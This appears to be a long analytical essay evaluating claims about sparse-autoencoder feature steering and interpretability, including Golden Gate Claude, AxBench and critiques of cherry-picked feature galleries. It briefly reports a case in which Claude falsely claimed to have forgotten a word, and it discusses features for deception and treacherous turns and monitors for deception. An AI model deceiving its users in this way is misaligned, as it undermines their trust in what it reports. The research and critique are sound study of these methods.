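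The team set the steering strength separately for each feature, because the strength needed to produce interesting behaviour varied. They don't report how many features, prompts or strengths they tried without success. The examples are therefore good evidence that steering can produce such behaviour, but they don't show how often it does.

The feature for errors in code is the best documented of the twelve, because the researchers tested other explanations for it. They first noticed it firing on a misspelled variable, "rihgt", in a short Python program. It also fired on the same mistake in C and Scheme, so it was not specific to Python. It did not fire on the same misspelling in an English sentence, and it did fire on division by zero, where nothing is misspelled, so it was not just detecting typing errors. Each of these tests could have refuted the interpretation, so they are much stronger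 evidence for it than more matching excerpts would be.

The paper's most surprising result came from clamping the same feature to −5 and adding one extra prompt symbol to the end of the input, which led the model to rewrite the faulty program without the bug. Templeton and colleagues call this example "somewhat delicate" because it depended on the details of the prompt. They also traced the features behind the model's answer to a question about the capital of the state where the basketball player Kobe Bryant played. The features for Bryant, Los Angeles, the Lakers, California and capitals all contributed to the answer. The researchers call this a "somewhat cherry-picked example" and add that some other prompts exposed no interesting intermediate steps.

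### Labels for the safety-relevant features

Nobody can read through 34 million features, so the team searched for the ones they wanted. Usually they wrote a prompt about a topic and looked at which features fired most strongly. They often used several prompts, sometimes written by Claude, and kept the features that fired on all of them but not on contrasting prompts. Automatic labels helped them quickly identify the features they found.

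The search produced about 90 features that the paper's appendix lists as potentially relevant to safety, under headings such as power-seeking, deception and weapons of mass destruction. The search was broad enough that the features under "Deception and social manipulation" include one for text that expresses an opinion or takes a stance.

A feature's label can affect how alarming it seems. In the main text, Templeton and colleagues label one feature "Treacherous turns", an AI safety term for when an AI system behaves well until it is strong enough to betray its makers. The excerpts beneath it concern a company that breaks its promises after an acquisition, a website that introduces advertising once it dominates its market, and a prosecutor who breaks a deal. The appendix labels the same feature "People exposing their true goals after a triggering event", which also fits the excerpts but would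 not alarm a reader.

The authors tried to reassure readers. They wrote that such features shouldn't surprise anyone, because the model had read countless stories about betrayal and killer robots, and that knowing about lies differs from telling them. When they asked the model about itself, features for ghosts, entrapment and self-aware AI became active, but they noted that a model might use such features merely to explain that it has no feelings. They also stated that the work didn't show that any feature was useful for safety.

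The closest the paper comes to a safety task is a case study of deception. The researchers asked the model to forget a word, and it claimed that it had, although a model of this kind can't do that. A feature for internal conflict was active just before the answer. Clamping this feature to twice its maximum made the model repeat the word and explain that it couldn't forget it. Clamping a feature for openness and honesty also worked. This is an appealing example of finding a way to change the model's behavior that nobody would have thought to look for, but it comes from a single prompt, and the researchers chose the internal conflict feature by looking at that prompt.

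An appendix compares SAE steering with a method that takes less compute on seven concepts. For each concept, the team took the one or two example texts that had helped them find the feature, added contrasting texts, and computed a steering vector from the difference between the model's activations on the two sets. This vector worked about as well as the feature for two concepts and failed for the other five.

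Templeton and colleagues took the seven cases from those where feature steering had already succeeded, so the SAE was bound to score seven out of seven. Suppose that each method works on 29% of all concepts, and that success with one has no bearing on success with the other. Among concepts where the SAE worked, the example-based vector should then succeed on 29%, or two in seven. Two equally good methods could therefore produce the same result. Templeton and colleagues also noted that a vector built from more examples might do as well as a feature or better.

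The researchers also listed more basic limitations. The text they used to train the dictionaries included none of the dialogues on which Anthropic had fine-tuned Claude. They had no agreed measure of a good dictionary, so they relied on a training loss that they hoped would track interpretability. They thought the model probably had orders of magnitude more features than they had found, and that finding them all with current methods would take more computing power than training the model did.

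### One day with the bridge

Later that week, Anthropic let anyone talk to the steered model by clicking a small bridge logo on its chatbot's website. When a user asked for a love story, the model was likely to write about a car that couldn't wait to cross its beloved bridge on a foggy day. If someone asked what it thought it looked like, it would probably describe the bridge. Anthropic warned that the model might behave in unexpected, even jarring, ways, and took it offline after 24 hours.

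Anthropic said it wanted Golden Gate Claude to let people see the impact that interpretability could have. It wrote that being able to find and alter features in Claude made it more confident that it was beginning to understand how large language models really work. It described the intervention as "a precise, surgical change" to the model's internal activations.

The description fits the intervention better than the resulting behaviour. Anthropic changed one direction out of millions, which is precise, but the chatbot then brought up the bridge in most conversations, which is hardly a precise change in behaviour. The method would not have suited someone who wanted the model to know more about bridges and otherwise stay the same.

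The public version of Golden Gate Claude was better evidence than the printed examples because users chose the prompts and Anthropic couldn't select the outputs. If the effect had worked only on a few carefully worded questions, thousands of users would soon have noticed. The demonstration therefore shows that the effect exists and gives considerable evidence that it was reliable for this one feature, even though Anthropic published no count of how many replies mentioned the bridge.

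Golden Gate Claude provides much less evidence about other features. The public saw only this one, which Anthropic picked, and a famous landmark is close to an ideal subject because anyone can tell at a glance whether a reply mentions it. Judging whether a model with a clamped honesty feature has become more honest would require checking its claims. During the demonstration, users also could not compare the steered model with one that had simply been instructed to be obsessed with the bridge. Anthropic later ran a quantitative test of steering.

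### From the demonstration to headlines, policy and money

The *New York Times* covered the research the day the paper came out, in an article by Kevin Roose with the measured headline *A.I.'s Black Boxes Just Got a Little Less Mysterious*. Anthropic had prepared for readers outside the field. In the acknowledgements, Templeton and colleagues thank the company's communications team for supporting the public presentation of the work and its policy team for helping with a two-page policy brief.

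Technical readers were enthusiastic too. Simon Willison, a software developer with a widely read blog, linked to the paper by Templeton and colleagues with the words "Big advances" and singled out the sycophancy features as a delightful detail. *Unveiling the Mind of Claude 3 Sonnet*, a United Nations University blog post, described the research as a significant step towards demystifying AI and a way to more responsible technology.

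The organisers of a reading group drew a broad conclusion from this one example. In their notice for a session called *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, they asked how well the techniques had scaled to large models, answered "Really well", and described Golden Gate Claude in the next sentence. One working feature is evidence that scaling is possible, but it doesn't show how well the other 34 million turned out. To judge that, the organisers needed the random samples, which are in the same paper as the Golden Gate feature but are much less interesting to read.

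The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz made the boldest policy claim in a submission to a House of Lords inquiry into large language models. It argued that recent advances had resolved the "black box" problem, the worry that nobody can see why a model produces its answers. Critics of interpretability hype often cite this sentence. The Lords committee published its final report in February 2024, before the Claude 3 Sonnet paper and Golden Gate Claude, so neither can have inspired the claim. The one-layer paper by Bricken and colleagues, published in October 2023, may have contributed, although this is a guess. If it did, the firm claimed far more than the researchers had. Anthropic's announcement of the paper described only "a path to breaking down complex neural networks into parts we can understand".

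*The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), an essay on AI safety by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, contains the clearest link between the demonstration and an argument about resources. Amodei recalled Golden Gate Claude, which had gone offline a year earlier, as the most memorable use of the method. He urged companies and governments to put more resources into interpretability and set the goal that by 2027 it should reliably detect most problems in a model.

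Golden Gate Claude's effect on investment is harder to trace. Goodfire, an interpretability start-up that had offered developers a service for steering SAE features in open models, raised $50 million in the same month, and Anthropic was among the investors. The service used the same method as Golden Gate Claude, but that doesn't show that the demonstration persuaded anyone to invest, and investors had other reasons to be interested in AI companies in 2025.

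Growth in the field is no better as proof. In a hiring call in the April 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Olah and colleagues already described mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer neural networks, as small but growing quite quickly. Golden Gate Claude was released a month later, so any rise in applicants or funding after that might have happened anyway.

### Ten predictions, three of them met

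Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher and persistent critic of interpretability research, published ten predictions shortly before the paper appeared. They are a rare example of someone stating in advance what a demonstration would have to include to be impressive. The Manifold prediction market *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen* preserves the list with Casper's probabilities.

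| Prediction about the paper | Casper's probability | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| People look at what activates features and judge whether it makes sense | 99% | Yes |
| Researchers pick interpretable features and turn them up or down | 95% | Yes |
| A cherry-picked proof of concept for a useful type of task | 80% | Yes |
| Fine-tuning a model through its SAE beats standard methods | 20% | No |
| Running a model through its SAE removes abilities that the SAE's training data didn't cover | 20% | No |
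| Finding and fixing a harmful behaviour that the SAE's training data did cover | 25% | No |
| Finding and fixing a new flaw that the data didn't cover | 5% | No |
| Using high reconstruction error to detect anomalies such as jailbreaks | 15% | No |
| Training a model to withstand attacks made through SAE features | 10% | No |
| Making arbitrary edits, which nobody chose by looking at the features first | 5% | No |

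Casper scored the paper by giving it 1 − *p* points for each prediction it met and taking away *p* points for each one it missed, where *p* is his probability. The sum simplifies to the number of predictions met minus the total of the probabilities:

$$3 - 3.74 = -0.74$$

Casper concluded that the paper had fallen short of his expectations, but his score of −0.74 is weak evidence for that. If the ten outcomes were independent, his own probabilities would give the score a standard deviation of about 1, so −0.74 is an ordinary result. Under the same assumption, his probabilities would give a 33% chance that the paper would achieve none of the last seven outcomes. Casper noted that the outcomes on a later list, which he scored the same way, weren't independent. He forecast well, giving more than 50% to every outcome that occurred and less than 50% to every one that didn't.

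The pattern in the table is more informative than the score. All three predictions that came true describe things that interpretability researchers had done before, and two of them involve cherry-picking by design. Most of the other seven would have required SAEs to beat another method or to handle cases that weren't chosen to suit them. In the last one, Casper suggested taking a random subset of the edits from an earlier paper on model editing and trying to reproduce them with SAE features. That would have been an easy way to guard against selection, because other researchers had drawn up the list of edits for another purpose.

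Casper later called Golden Gate Claude an impressive piece of "streetlight" editing, after the man who searches for his keys under the lamp because the light is better there. Anthropic had found a bridge feature and then shown that this feature could make the model talk about bridges. Casper would have preferred a demonstration of unlearning, which means removing harmful knowledge from a model. He thought the paper was somewhat overhyped, and it made him wonder about *safety-washing*, where a company earns credit for safety with work that hasn't made anything safer. He particularly worried that people with less knowledge or fewer scruples would exaggerate the progress to policymakers.

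*Scaling Monosemanticity* states its limits openly, which is a good defence against the charge of safety-washing. It repeatedly warns readers not to infer much about safety, labels one example as cherry-picked and includes a comparison in which a method that takes little compute sometimes did just as well. Casper's worry about policymakers still stands, because it concerns people who may never read those limitations. The reading-group notice shows how quickly even interested readers can judge the method from a single feature.

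A second reply is that scaling was itself the result. Before May 2024, nobody knew whether SAEs would find anything intelligible in a large commercial model. Casper gave almost no credit for this in his list. The closest entry, the first, earned the paper only 0.01 points because he was so certain the paper would meet it. Someone who had doubted that the method would scale should have been more impressed than Casper was, and could have been right to be. But successful scaling does not prove that the method is useful, which is what Casper had asked about.

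People also defend eye-catching results because they attract researchers to a neglected field. They plausibly do, and Golden Gate Claude surely made some people curious, but this is a benefit only if the method is worth working on. A misleading demonstration attracts researchers just as well as a sound one, and they then spend years on the wrong problem.

In the Manifold market that preserved Casper's list, the creator asked whether researchers would publicly accomplish at least eight of the ten things within another year, by 26 May 2025, on a model roughly as good as Claude 3 Sonnet or better. Three were already done, so this required five of the remaining seven. After the deadline, the creator presumed that it hadn't happened, invited anyone who disagreed to make the case, and resolved the question as NO a few days later. The market's page doesn't show how many of the seven researchers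 had accomplished. The resolution implies fewer than five, which could still mean one or two.

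## Steering measured across many concepts and prompts

In October 2024, five months after Golden Gate Claude went offline, Anthropic published *Evaluating feature steering*, which tested steering using scores instead of transcripts. Esin Durmus and colleagues steered 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet related to social bias or political ideology and ran the same multiple-choice tests for each. They had chosen the features based on the texts that activate them, not the effects of steering them, so the features were not selected for earlier successes.

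### Twenty-nine features and their side effects

To find out how strongly they could steer the model, the team first tried strengths from −20 to 20 and measured accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, and PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research. Between −5 and 5, steering reduced accuracy relatively little for all 29 features. Outside that range, accuracy fell sharply, sometimes until the model was unusable. If these strengths are on the same scale as those in the original paper, Golden Gate Claude, which ran at ten times the bridge feature's maximum, was well outside the safe range. The people who enjoyed talking to it weren't testing its accuracy on questions like these.

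Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) object in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* that stable accuracy within the safe range does not prove precise control, because steering a feature that does nothing would also leave accuracy unchanged. Anthropic's bias tests answer this objection for some of the features, since steering them within the range clearly changed the model's answers.

Steering a feature didn't always change the answers its label would suggest. When the team turned a feature labelled "Gender bias awareness" up from −5 to 5, the model's gender bias score on BBQ, a benchmark of questions that invite stereotyped answers, rose by 10%, and its age bias score rose by 13%. Someone going by the label might have expected the gender score to fall and the age score to stay the same. A feature for anti-abortion views raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50%, as expected,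 but it also raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, which a before-and-after pair of answers about abortion would not have shown. A feature specifically about immigration changed the share of anti-immigration answers by only 3.9%.

Turning up either "Neutrality and Impartiality" or "Multiple perspectives and balance" tended to lower the bias scores in all nine of BBQ's categories. At a strength of 5, the feature for multiple perspectives cut the age bias score by 17% and the overall score by about 3%, without lowering accuracy on the benchmark. Chance is a poor explanation for a drop across nine categories that could have been predicted from the features' labels, although it would probably produce a few improvements among 29 features with noisy measurements (the team sampled ten answers per question). These results are some evidence that steering is useful for safety, but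 answering multiple-choice questions is very different from what a deployed assistant does.

Anthropic also ran a small comparison of steering and prompting on the abortion and immigration questions. Steering and written instructions had similar on-target and off-target effects. The team called this finding preliminary and concluded that steering might not yet be a reliable way to make targeted changes.

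### AxBench

Twenty-nine features are few out of millions, and all of them concerned similar topics. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, built a much broader test, which also let rival methods attempt the same task. They used two open models from Google, Gemma 2 with 2 billion and with 9 billion parameters, and steered each at two different layers. For each layer, the test works like this:

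1. Sample 500 concepts from the automatic labels of a public set of SAEs for these models.
2. For each concept, collect 144 example answers, half of which contain the concept. GPT-4o mini writes those, and the whole set costs less than a cent. Methods that need labelled examples learn from it.
3. Draw ten ordinary instructions, such as a request for a concert review, without regard to the concept. Have the steered model answer them at each of 14 strengths.
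4. Ask a language model to rate every answer 0, 1 or 2 on each of three questions: whether it contains the concept, whether it responds to the instruction, and whether it is fluent.
5. Pick the best strength using five of the instructions, and report the score on the other five.

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the ratings for concept (*c*), instruction (*i*) and fluency (*f*):

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{c}+\frac{1}{i}+\frac{1}{f}}$$

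The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero. In one example from their own use of the benchmark, Jørgensen and Hansen steered a Gemma model with a feature for alcohol and asked how to say "good evening" in French. The model answered "Bonsoir" and then warned against drinking too much. The judge gave it 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, so the score is 3/(½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5. In another example, they used a feature for China, and the model answered a question about sights in Montgomery, Alabama with a guide to Beijing. It got 2 for the concept, 0 for the instruction and 1 for fluency. The ordinary average would be 1, but the harmonic mean is 0, so a chatbot fixated on a concept can be very entertaining and still fail this test.

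| Method | What it does | Gemma 2B | Gemma 9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Adds an instruction, written by another model, to include the concept | 0.71 | 1.07 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | Trains a small set of extra weights on the examples | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Learns one direction that both detects and produces the concept | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | Subtracts average activations without the concept from those with it | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.239 |
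| SAE | Adds the direction of the feature with the matching label | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | Adds the direction that a trained classifier uses | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.098 |

The possible scores for a single answer are 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 and 2. Since the lowest score above 0 is 1, an average of 0.165 means that at most 16.5% of the SAE-steered answers scored above 0. At least 44.7% of the prompted answers must have scored above 0 to reach their average, since no answer can score more than 2. The methods therefore differ mostly in how often they work, which a hand-picked example doesn't show.

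Prompting also improved by half from the smaller model to the larger one, while SAE steering barely changed. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but the result is consistent with larger models being better at following instructions.

Wu and colleagues also found that prompting beat SAE steering on 94.5% of concepts, counting a tie as half a win. The remaining 5.5% corresponds to about 27 concepts in 500, though many of those may be ties. A researcher could still use this benchmark to publish a gallery of real examples in which an SAE matches or beats a prompt.

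The test may have understated how well SAEs can steer. Wu and colleagues used automatic labels to choose both the concepts and the features, and these labels often describe particular words and miss more abstract ideas. If a label is wrong, the SAE gets a low score for failing to produce something its feature never represented. They acknowledge that poor labels explain at least part of the result. To avoid the problem, they tried choosing the feature that best detected each concept in the training examples, but this made steering slightly worse. The test also favored SAEs in one way, because every concept came from the SAE's own list. It therefore never included a concept missing from the dictionary, as a user's concept might be.

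Prompting is a reasonable baseline for anyone choosing a practical method, although Jørgensen and Hansen suggest it can seem unfair because developers train these models to follow instructions. Someone who wants a model to mention baseball has good reason to use that training and simply ask. Steering could still have advantages where prompts fail, such as when a user tries to talk the model out of its instructions, but the main AxBench score doesn't measure that.

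### The Eiffel Tower Llama

These scores are hard to reconcile with a chatbot that mentioned its bridge in most conversations. The Eiffel Tower Llama, a direct reconstruction of that demonstration, helps explain the difference. It is Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, steered with a feature from a middle layer. The texts that activate this feature most are clearly about the tower.

At a steering strength of 8, the model answered "Who are you?" by describing itself as a large metal structure, but its business ideas had no obvious connection to the tower. At 11, it worked the tower into its business ideas but answered "Who are you?" with repetitive gibberish. Neither strength worked for both questions, but readers of a blog post that showed only the two successful answers would not learn this.

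In a search over 50 prompts, the best strength was about half the typical size of the activations at that layer, or roughly twice the feature's highest observed activation. The model did not mention the tower at strengths below a narrow band around this value, and it produced strings such as "E E E E E" at strengths above the band. Anthropic had reported using five to ten times a feature's maximum activation for comparable effects in Claude 3 Sonnet, and it's unclear why that model stayed coherent.

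At the best steering strength, the steered Llama answered 400 new prompts and received average ratings of 1.03 for the concept, 1.35 for the instruction and 0.78 for fluency. The harmonic mean of those three averages is about 1.0, but when the harmonic mean was taken for each answer and then averaged, the score was only 0.44. It was lower because the good ratings often fell on different answers. A model can mention the tower incoherently in one answer, then write fluently about something else in the next. A score of 0.44 implies that at least 56% of the answers got a zero on one or more of the three ratings. Without steering, the same model scored 1.67 when prompted to refer to the Eiffel Tower in every response.

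The experiment had so far added a fixed vector. Clamping the feature at a fixed value instead raised the concept rating without harming fluency or attention to the instruction. This may be because later parts of the model counteract an added vector but can't counteract a clamped feature as easily, though this is a guess. Wu and colleagues had found clamping less effective than addition on the Gemma models. A penalty for repeated words and less random sampling made the text more fluent. Steering eight Eiffel Tower features in four layers at once helped only marginally. Even with these improvements, steering did worse than the one-paragraph prompt.

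A score of 0.44 is still well above the SAE average on AxBench. The scores aren't strictly comparable because the model and judge were different, but steering toward a famous landmark with a clean feature ought to be easier than steering toward a random entry from a list of labels. Anthropic probably had the same advantage when it chose a bridge.

The size of Claude 3 Sonnet might also have helped, but an informal experiment gives some reason to doubt this. The forum post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* describes an attempt to steer models of various sizes into saying that a caracara, a kind of falcon, was an owl. Small models gave the wrong answer before they lost much of their ability to write code, while larger ones became incoherent first. The experiment used one question about one pair of birds, and its vectors didn't come from an SAE, so it shouldn't settle the matter. Making a model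 state a falsehood is also different from making it change the subject.

### Coffee and coffins

The Eiffel Tower experiment tested one feature thoroughly, while Ronge and colleagues tested many more in less depth. They also used Llama 3.1 8B, with public SAEs for all 32 of its layers. They first reproduced Anthropic's main results. A feature in layer 18 labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" fired on passages about coffee in English, German and Japanese, and fired more strongly the closer a sentence came to the topic. When they turned it up, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita. When they turned it down, the model no longer named coffee as the Brazilian part of a Swedish breakfast. Features for sadness, for lists and for phrases like "would have" also behaved as their labels suggested.

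They then looked for problems. A feature in layer 29 labelled "references to coffee" responded to the letters "coff". It fired on "coffin", and when they suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead. Two other features with the same label fired on different words and had different effects when steered. A feature labelled for Morocco fired on "morsel" and "morals", and a feature supposedly about climate change was active on more than 96% of all tokens.

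Steering strength also caused problems. With a tennis feature at a strength of 1, the model's favourite sport changed from baseball to soccer, and it became tennis only at 2. A feature for coffee's effects on health produced coffee at 5, a cup of hot tea at 6, and text with damaged grammar at 8.

Ronge and colleagues acknowledge that they chose these examples too. They lacked the resources for a representative sample and wanted to caution against generalising from the examples others often cite. Choosing examples does less harm here than it would in a paper promoting the method, because the claims they attack are more general. The coffin example is enough to refute the idea that a user can trust a label without testing it, though it doesn't show how many labels are wrong. Some of the odder results may also be ordinary variation, since the main examples show a single continuation at each strength,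 and an unsteered model's output might well favour baseball in one run and soccer in the next.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, sampled 250 features from five layers of the smaller Gemma 2 model. They wrote separate descriptions of what activates each feature and of which words it promotes. Both descriptions passed their tests for 215 features, and in 70.7% of those, the two descriptions had different meanings. One feature, for example, activates on talk of progress but promotes British forms such as "whilst".

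That percentage overstates the problem for steering. In most of the mismatches the two meanings were related. A feature that responds to tourism promotes the names of destinations such as Malibu, which might suit someone steering towards tourism, and one that responds to trucks promotes words like "freight". Liu and colleagues found no supported connection for only about 7% of the 215. But their sample leaves out the 35 features for which at least one description failed, and those may well be harder to steer.

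### Choosing features by their effects

If labels describe what a feature responds to, and steering depends on what it promotes, the obvious remedy is to choose features by what they promote. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, turned this into a quick test. They compare a feature's direction with the model's output vocabulary to find the 20 tokens it should promote most. Then they give the model a neutral opening, "In my experience,", amplify the feature strongly, and look at whichever of the 20 tokens now ranks highest among the model's predictions. If that token has rank *r* in a vocabulary of *V* tokens, and probability *p*, then

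$$P=\left(1-\frac{r}{V}\right)p$$

The *output score* is *P* with the feature amplified minus *P* without. A feature that promotes words for hair had an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at a suitable strength made the model continue "She saw" with a description of a girl in a crowd whose hair was a mess. A feature that fires on the word "primary" scored almost zero. At high strength, it made the model repeat "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". In a random sample of features from every layer, those that closely matched the words they fired on were mostly in early layers, while those with high output scores were mostly in late layers. Few features had both properties.

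Arad and colleagues then repeated the SAE part of AxBench on the larger Gemma model and dropped the features with low output scores.

| SAE steering on the 9B model | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, all features | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Arad and colleagues, all features | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Arad and colleagues, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues describe the result as a two- to threefold improvement, comparing the bottom row with the top one. Compared with their own unfiltered run, the filter multiplied the score by about 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. At layer 31, repeating the experiment changed the score far more than the filter did. They suggest that a different draw of instructions or an unstable judge may be responsible. Either would also make it risky to compare their SAE scores with Wu and colleagues' scores for other methods,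 such as 0.630 and 0.401 for ReFT-r1, because those methods might also have done better in a second run. Prompting scored high enough, at 1.075 and 1.072, that this uncertainty hardly affects its comparison with SAEs.

Dropping the features that don't work can be a legitimate part of a method, rather than cherry-picking, if the selection rule doesn't use the results on which the method is judged. A doctor may likewise prescribe a drug only to patients whose blood test predicts that it will help. The output score meets this condition because Arad and colleagues compute it from one neutral prompt, and the AxBench judge then rates answers to other instructions. However, they tried four thresholds and drew attention to the best, so a little of the reported result may be due to luck.

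Without a separate test, luck can inflate a reported score more than readers might expect. Suppose a feature works equally well at every strength, scoring 1.2 on 13.75% of answers and 0 on the rest, so its true average is 0.165. A tester tries 14 strengths, collects five independent answers at each, and reports the best average. That figure will typically be about 0.52, more than three times the true average. To avoid this, Wu and colleagues choose the strength using five instructions and score it on five others.

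Held-out testing protects against luck, but it doesn't make the methods' averages comparable. The filter removes concepts from the average without improving any feature, while the rival methods' averages cover all 500. Suppose a filter keeps 200 of 500 concepts and those average 0.546. The method can't help a user who wants one of the other 300. Counting those as zeros lowers the average to 0.218, below the 0.293 that Arad and colleagues got at layer 20 without any filter. A fair report therefore needs to include the share of concepts that survive the filter and the rivals' scores on those same concepts.

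Liu and colleagues take the first of these into account by plotting the score against the share of concepts kept. They had a language model judge from their descriptions of each feature whether it would steer well, then tested the choices on held-out scores for 500 concepts in the smaller Gemma model. Averaged over the whole curve, their selection beat no selection by 23.2% and the output score by 30.5%, which implies that filtering by output score did about 6% worse than not filtering at all. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, found that choosing features by how far they shift the model's confidence in its next token worked better than either the output score or no selection on all three models they tried. Choosing features by their effects seems to help, but researchers haven't settled on a measure of those effects that works everywhere.

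Jørgensen and Hansen changed the labels as well as the selection. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums whose users tag each post with its topics. For each tag, they looked for a feature that was active on posts with the tag and inactive on others. They dropped rare tags and features with very low output scores, and kept the 50 best matches. They tested each pair on 20 AxBench instructions, using some to choose the steering strength and the rest to score it.

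Features chosen this way scored close to LoRA on several forums, far above the usual SAE result. The researchers had tuned their procedure on one layer and seven forums, and the improvement carried over to a second layer and four forums they hadn't used for tuning. This is good evidence that the improvement came from the procedure and not just a lucky set of features. The improvement didn't carry over to Llama 3.1 8B, which they couldn't steer well.

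The comparison with LoRA is less solid. The LoRA score came from Wu and colleagues' original concepts, and the new tags, such as "baseball", are simpler. Prompting scored better on the new concepts than on the originals, and LoRA might have too if rerun. Prompting still beat steering overall. The gap mostly closed on the concept rating alone, so the steered model did talk about the right subject, but it lost more fluency and attention to the question in doing so. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering "controlled damage" and think its main use is in research, to check that a feature really causes what its label describes.

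They also found mistakes by the judge. When a feature for Spain led the model to write a code comment in Spanish, the judge didn't detect the concept. Such errors probably lowered steering's scores more than prompting's, since a prompted model tends to name its topic outright, but they are unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one on AxBench.

### Steering vectors made without an SAE

The poor AxBench results for difference-in-means suggest that SAEs aren't the only source of trouble. Vector steering had its own demonstrations before Golden Gate Claude. In 2023, Alex Turner and colleagues changed the mood and topic of GPT-2's writing by adding vectors to its activations. One vector was the difference between the model's activations on the words "Love" and "Hate". Computing it took no training and almost no data, and the before-and-after texts were striking.

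Later tests found that the effects of steering varied widely around the average. Tan and colleagues reported in 2024 that the same vector could have very different effects on different inputs, and that for some concepts a reasonable change to the prompt made it fail. Braun and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, built vectors with seven kinds of prompt. All seven moved the model in the intended direction on average, but the effect varied greatly between samples and was often the opposite of the intended one. Someone who tried ten questions could therefore easily find one that made steering look effective.

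Braun and colleagues could partly predict where steering would work. A steering vector is the average difference in activations over many pairs of texts, and it tends to steer well if the individual differences point in much the same direction. If they point in many directions, there may be no single direction for that behaviour, and the average suits few inputs. A researcher can measure how closely the differences align before steering anything.

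Results also vary between models. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues tested three other steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families. The methods' inventors had tested them on a handful of models. The methods' effectiveness varied substantially, so success on one or two models was a poor guide to the rest.

Steering does sometimes beat prompting. In *Shifting Perspectives*, Siddique, Khalid and colleagues used part of the BBQ benchmark to make a vector for each of eight kinds of social bias, and tuned each vector separately. The vectors did better than prompting in all their comparisons. The average improvement was 12.8% on BBQ, 8.3% on a second benchmark and 1% on a third. The gains were largest on the benchmark that had supplied the training examples, so a developer working with a different kind of bias question should probably expect gains closer to the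 lower figures.

Such a lead may not last, as a Google DeepMind team found in a project on its Gemini models that Turner and Mark Kurzeja described in 2025. The team trained a vector on 256 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. On the first version of Gemini 1.5 Flash, the vector raised accuracy by 16 percentage points, while putting the same 256 questions and answers into the prompt raised it by about 4. Colleagues who wanted to use the technique strongly preferred the steered model to a prompted one.

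Then Google updated Gemini 1.5. The vector still worked, raising accuracy from 75% to 92.6%, but the prompt with 256 examples now reached 95%, as did LoRA, and the same colleagues now preferred the prompted model. Steering was no weaker on this test, but it had lost its advantage because the new model didn't share the old one's unusual difficulty learning from examples in its prompt, so the team ended the project.

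The team had also drawn a wrong conclusion from its measurements. On HaluEval, a test of whether a model can recognise made-up answers, the first vector had seemed to raise accuracy from 25% to 56% on one set of questions. The team later discovered that a data error had swapped the right and wrong answers to every question. They now recommend reading a representative sample of any dataset before trusting a score based on it.

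## Feature galleries tested against random controls and simple baselines

Feature galleries seldom offer a representative sample either, because most show only each feature's strongest examples.

### What the strongest examples leave out

Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 messages contain deception, and that a feature labelled "deception" fires on 80 messages, 78 of them deceptive. Its precision is 97.5% (78 of 80), but its recall is only 7.8% (78 of 1,000). A second feature fires on 1,000 messages, 950 of them deceptive, so its precision and recall are both 95%. The twenty strongest examples would probably look equally clean for both features, but a monitor built on the first would miss 922 deceptive messages, compared with 50 for the second.

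Publishing every text on which the first feature fires wouldn't expose the problem, because the missed messages aren't among them. Finding them requires starting with texts that contain the concept and checking whether the feature responds. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) did this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* for a feature in the open model Gemma 2 9B labeled "mentions of living rooms". They scored it by AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The feature scored 0.99 at picking out English sentences containing the phrase "living room", but only 0.64 on French ones. It didn't fire on the French phrase at all. The label describes the English examples well, but most readers would expect a feature for living rooms to work in French too, especially after seeing the bridge feature respond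 in several languages.

The examples that most activate a feature can also suggest a meaning that depends on which texts the researcher searched. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) examined single neurons in the last layer of BERT, an early Google language model. Among 164,246 questions from the website Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. In passages from Wikipedia, the top sentences opened with a date and described historical events. In a sample from online novels, they described characters pulling things out of pockets and briefcases. A researcher who searched only one of these collections could have found a consistent set of examples and still mislabeled the neuron.

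Neuron 221 was not an isolated case. Bolukbasi and colleagues had two annotators judge each set of ten sentences without telling them whether the sentences were a direction's strongest examples or chosen at random.

| Origin of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest examples for a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Strongest examples for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
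| Random draw from a dataset | 29 | 14% |

A neuron's strongest examples tend to share a theme, whereas randomly drawn examples rarely did. But the strongest examples for a random direction share one just as often, so the theme is hardly evidence that a neuron stands for anything in particular. Bolukbasi and colleagues think this happens because BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to be about the same thing. Each collection of texts also occupies its own region of the activation space, which is why the theme changes between collections. The annotators' imagination also played a part, since one reported an average of 0.56 patterns per set and another 1.6.

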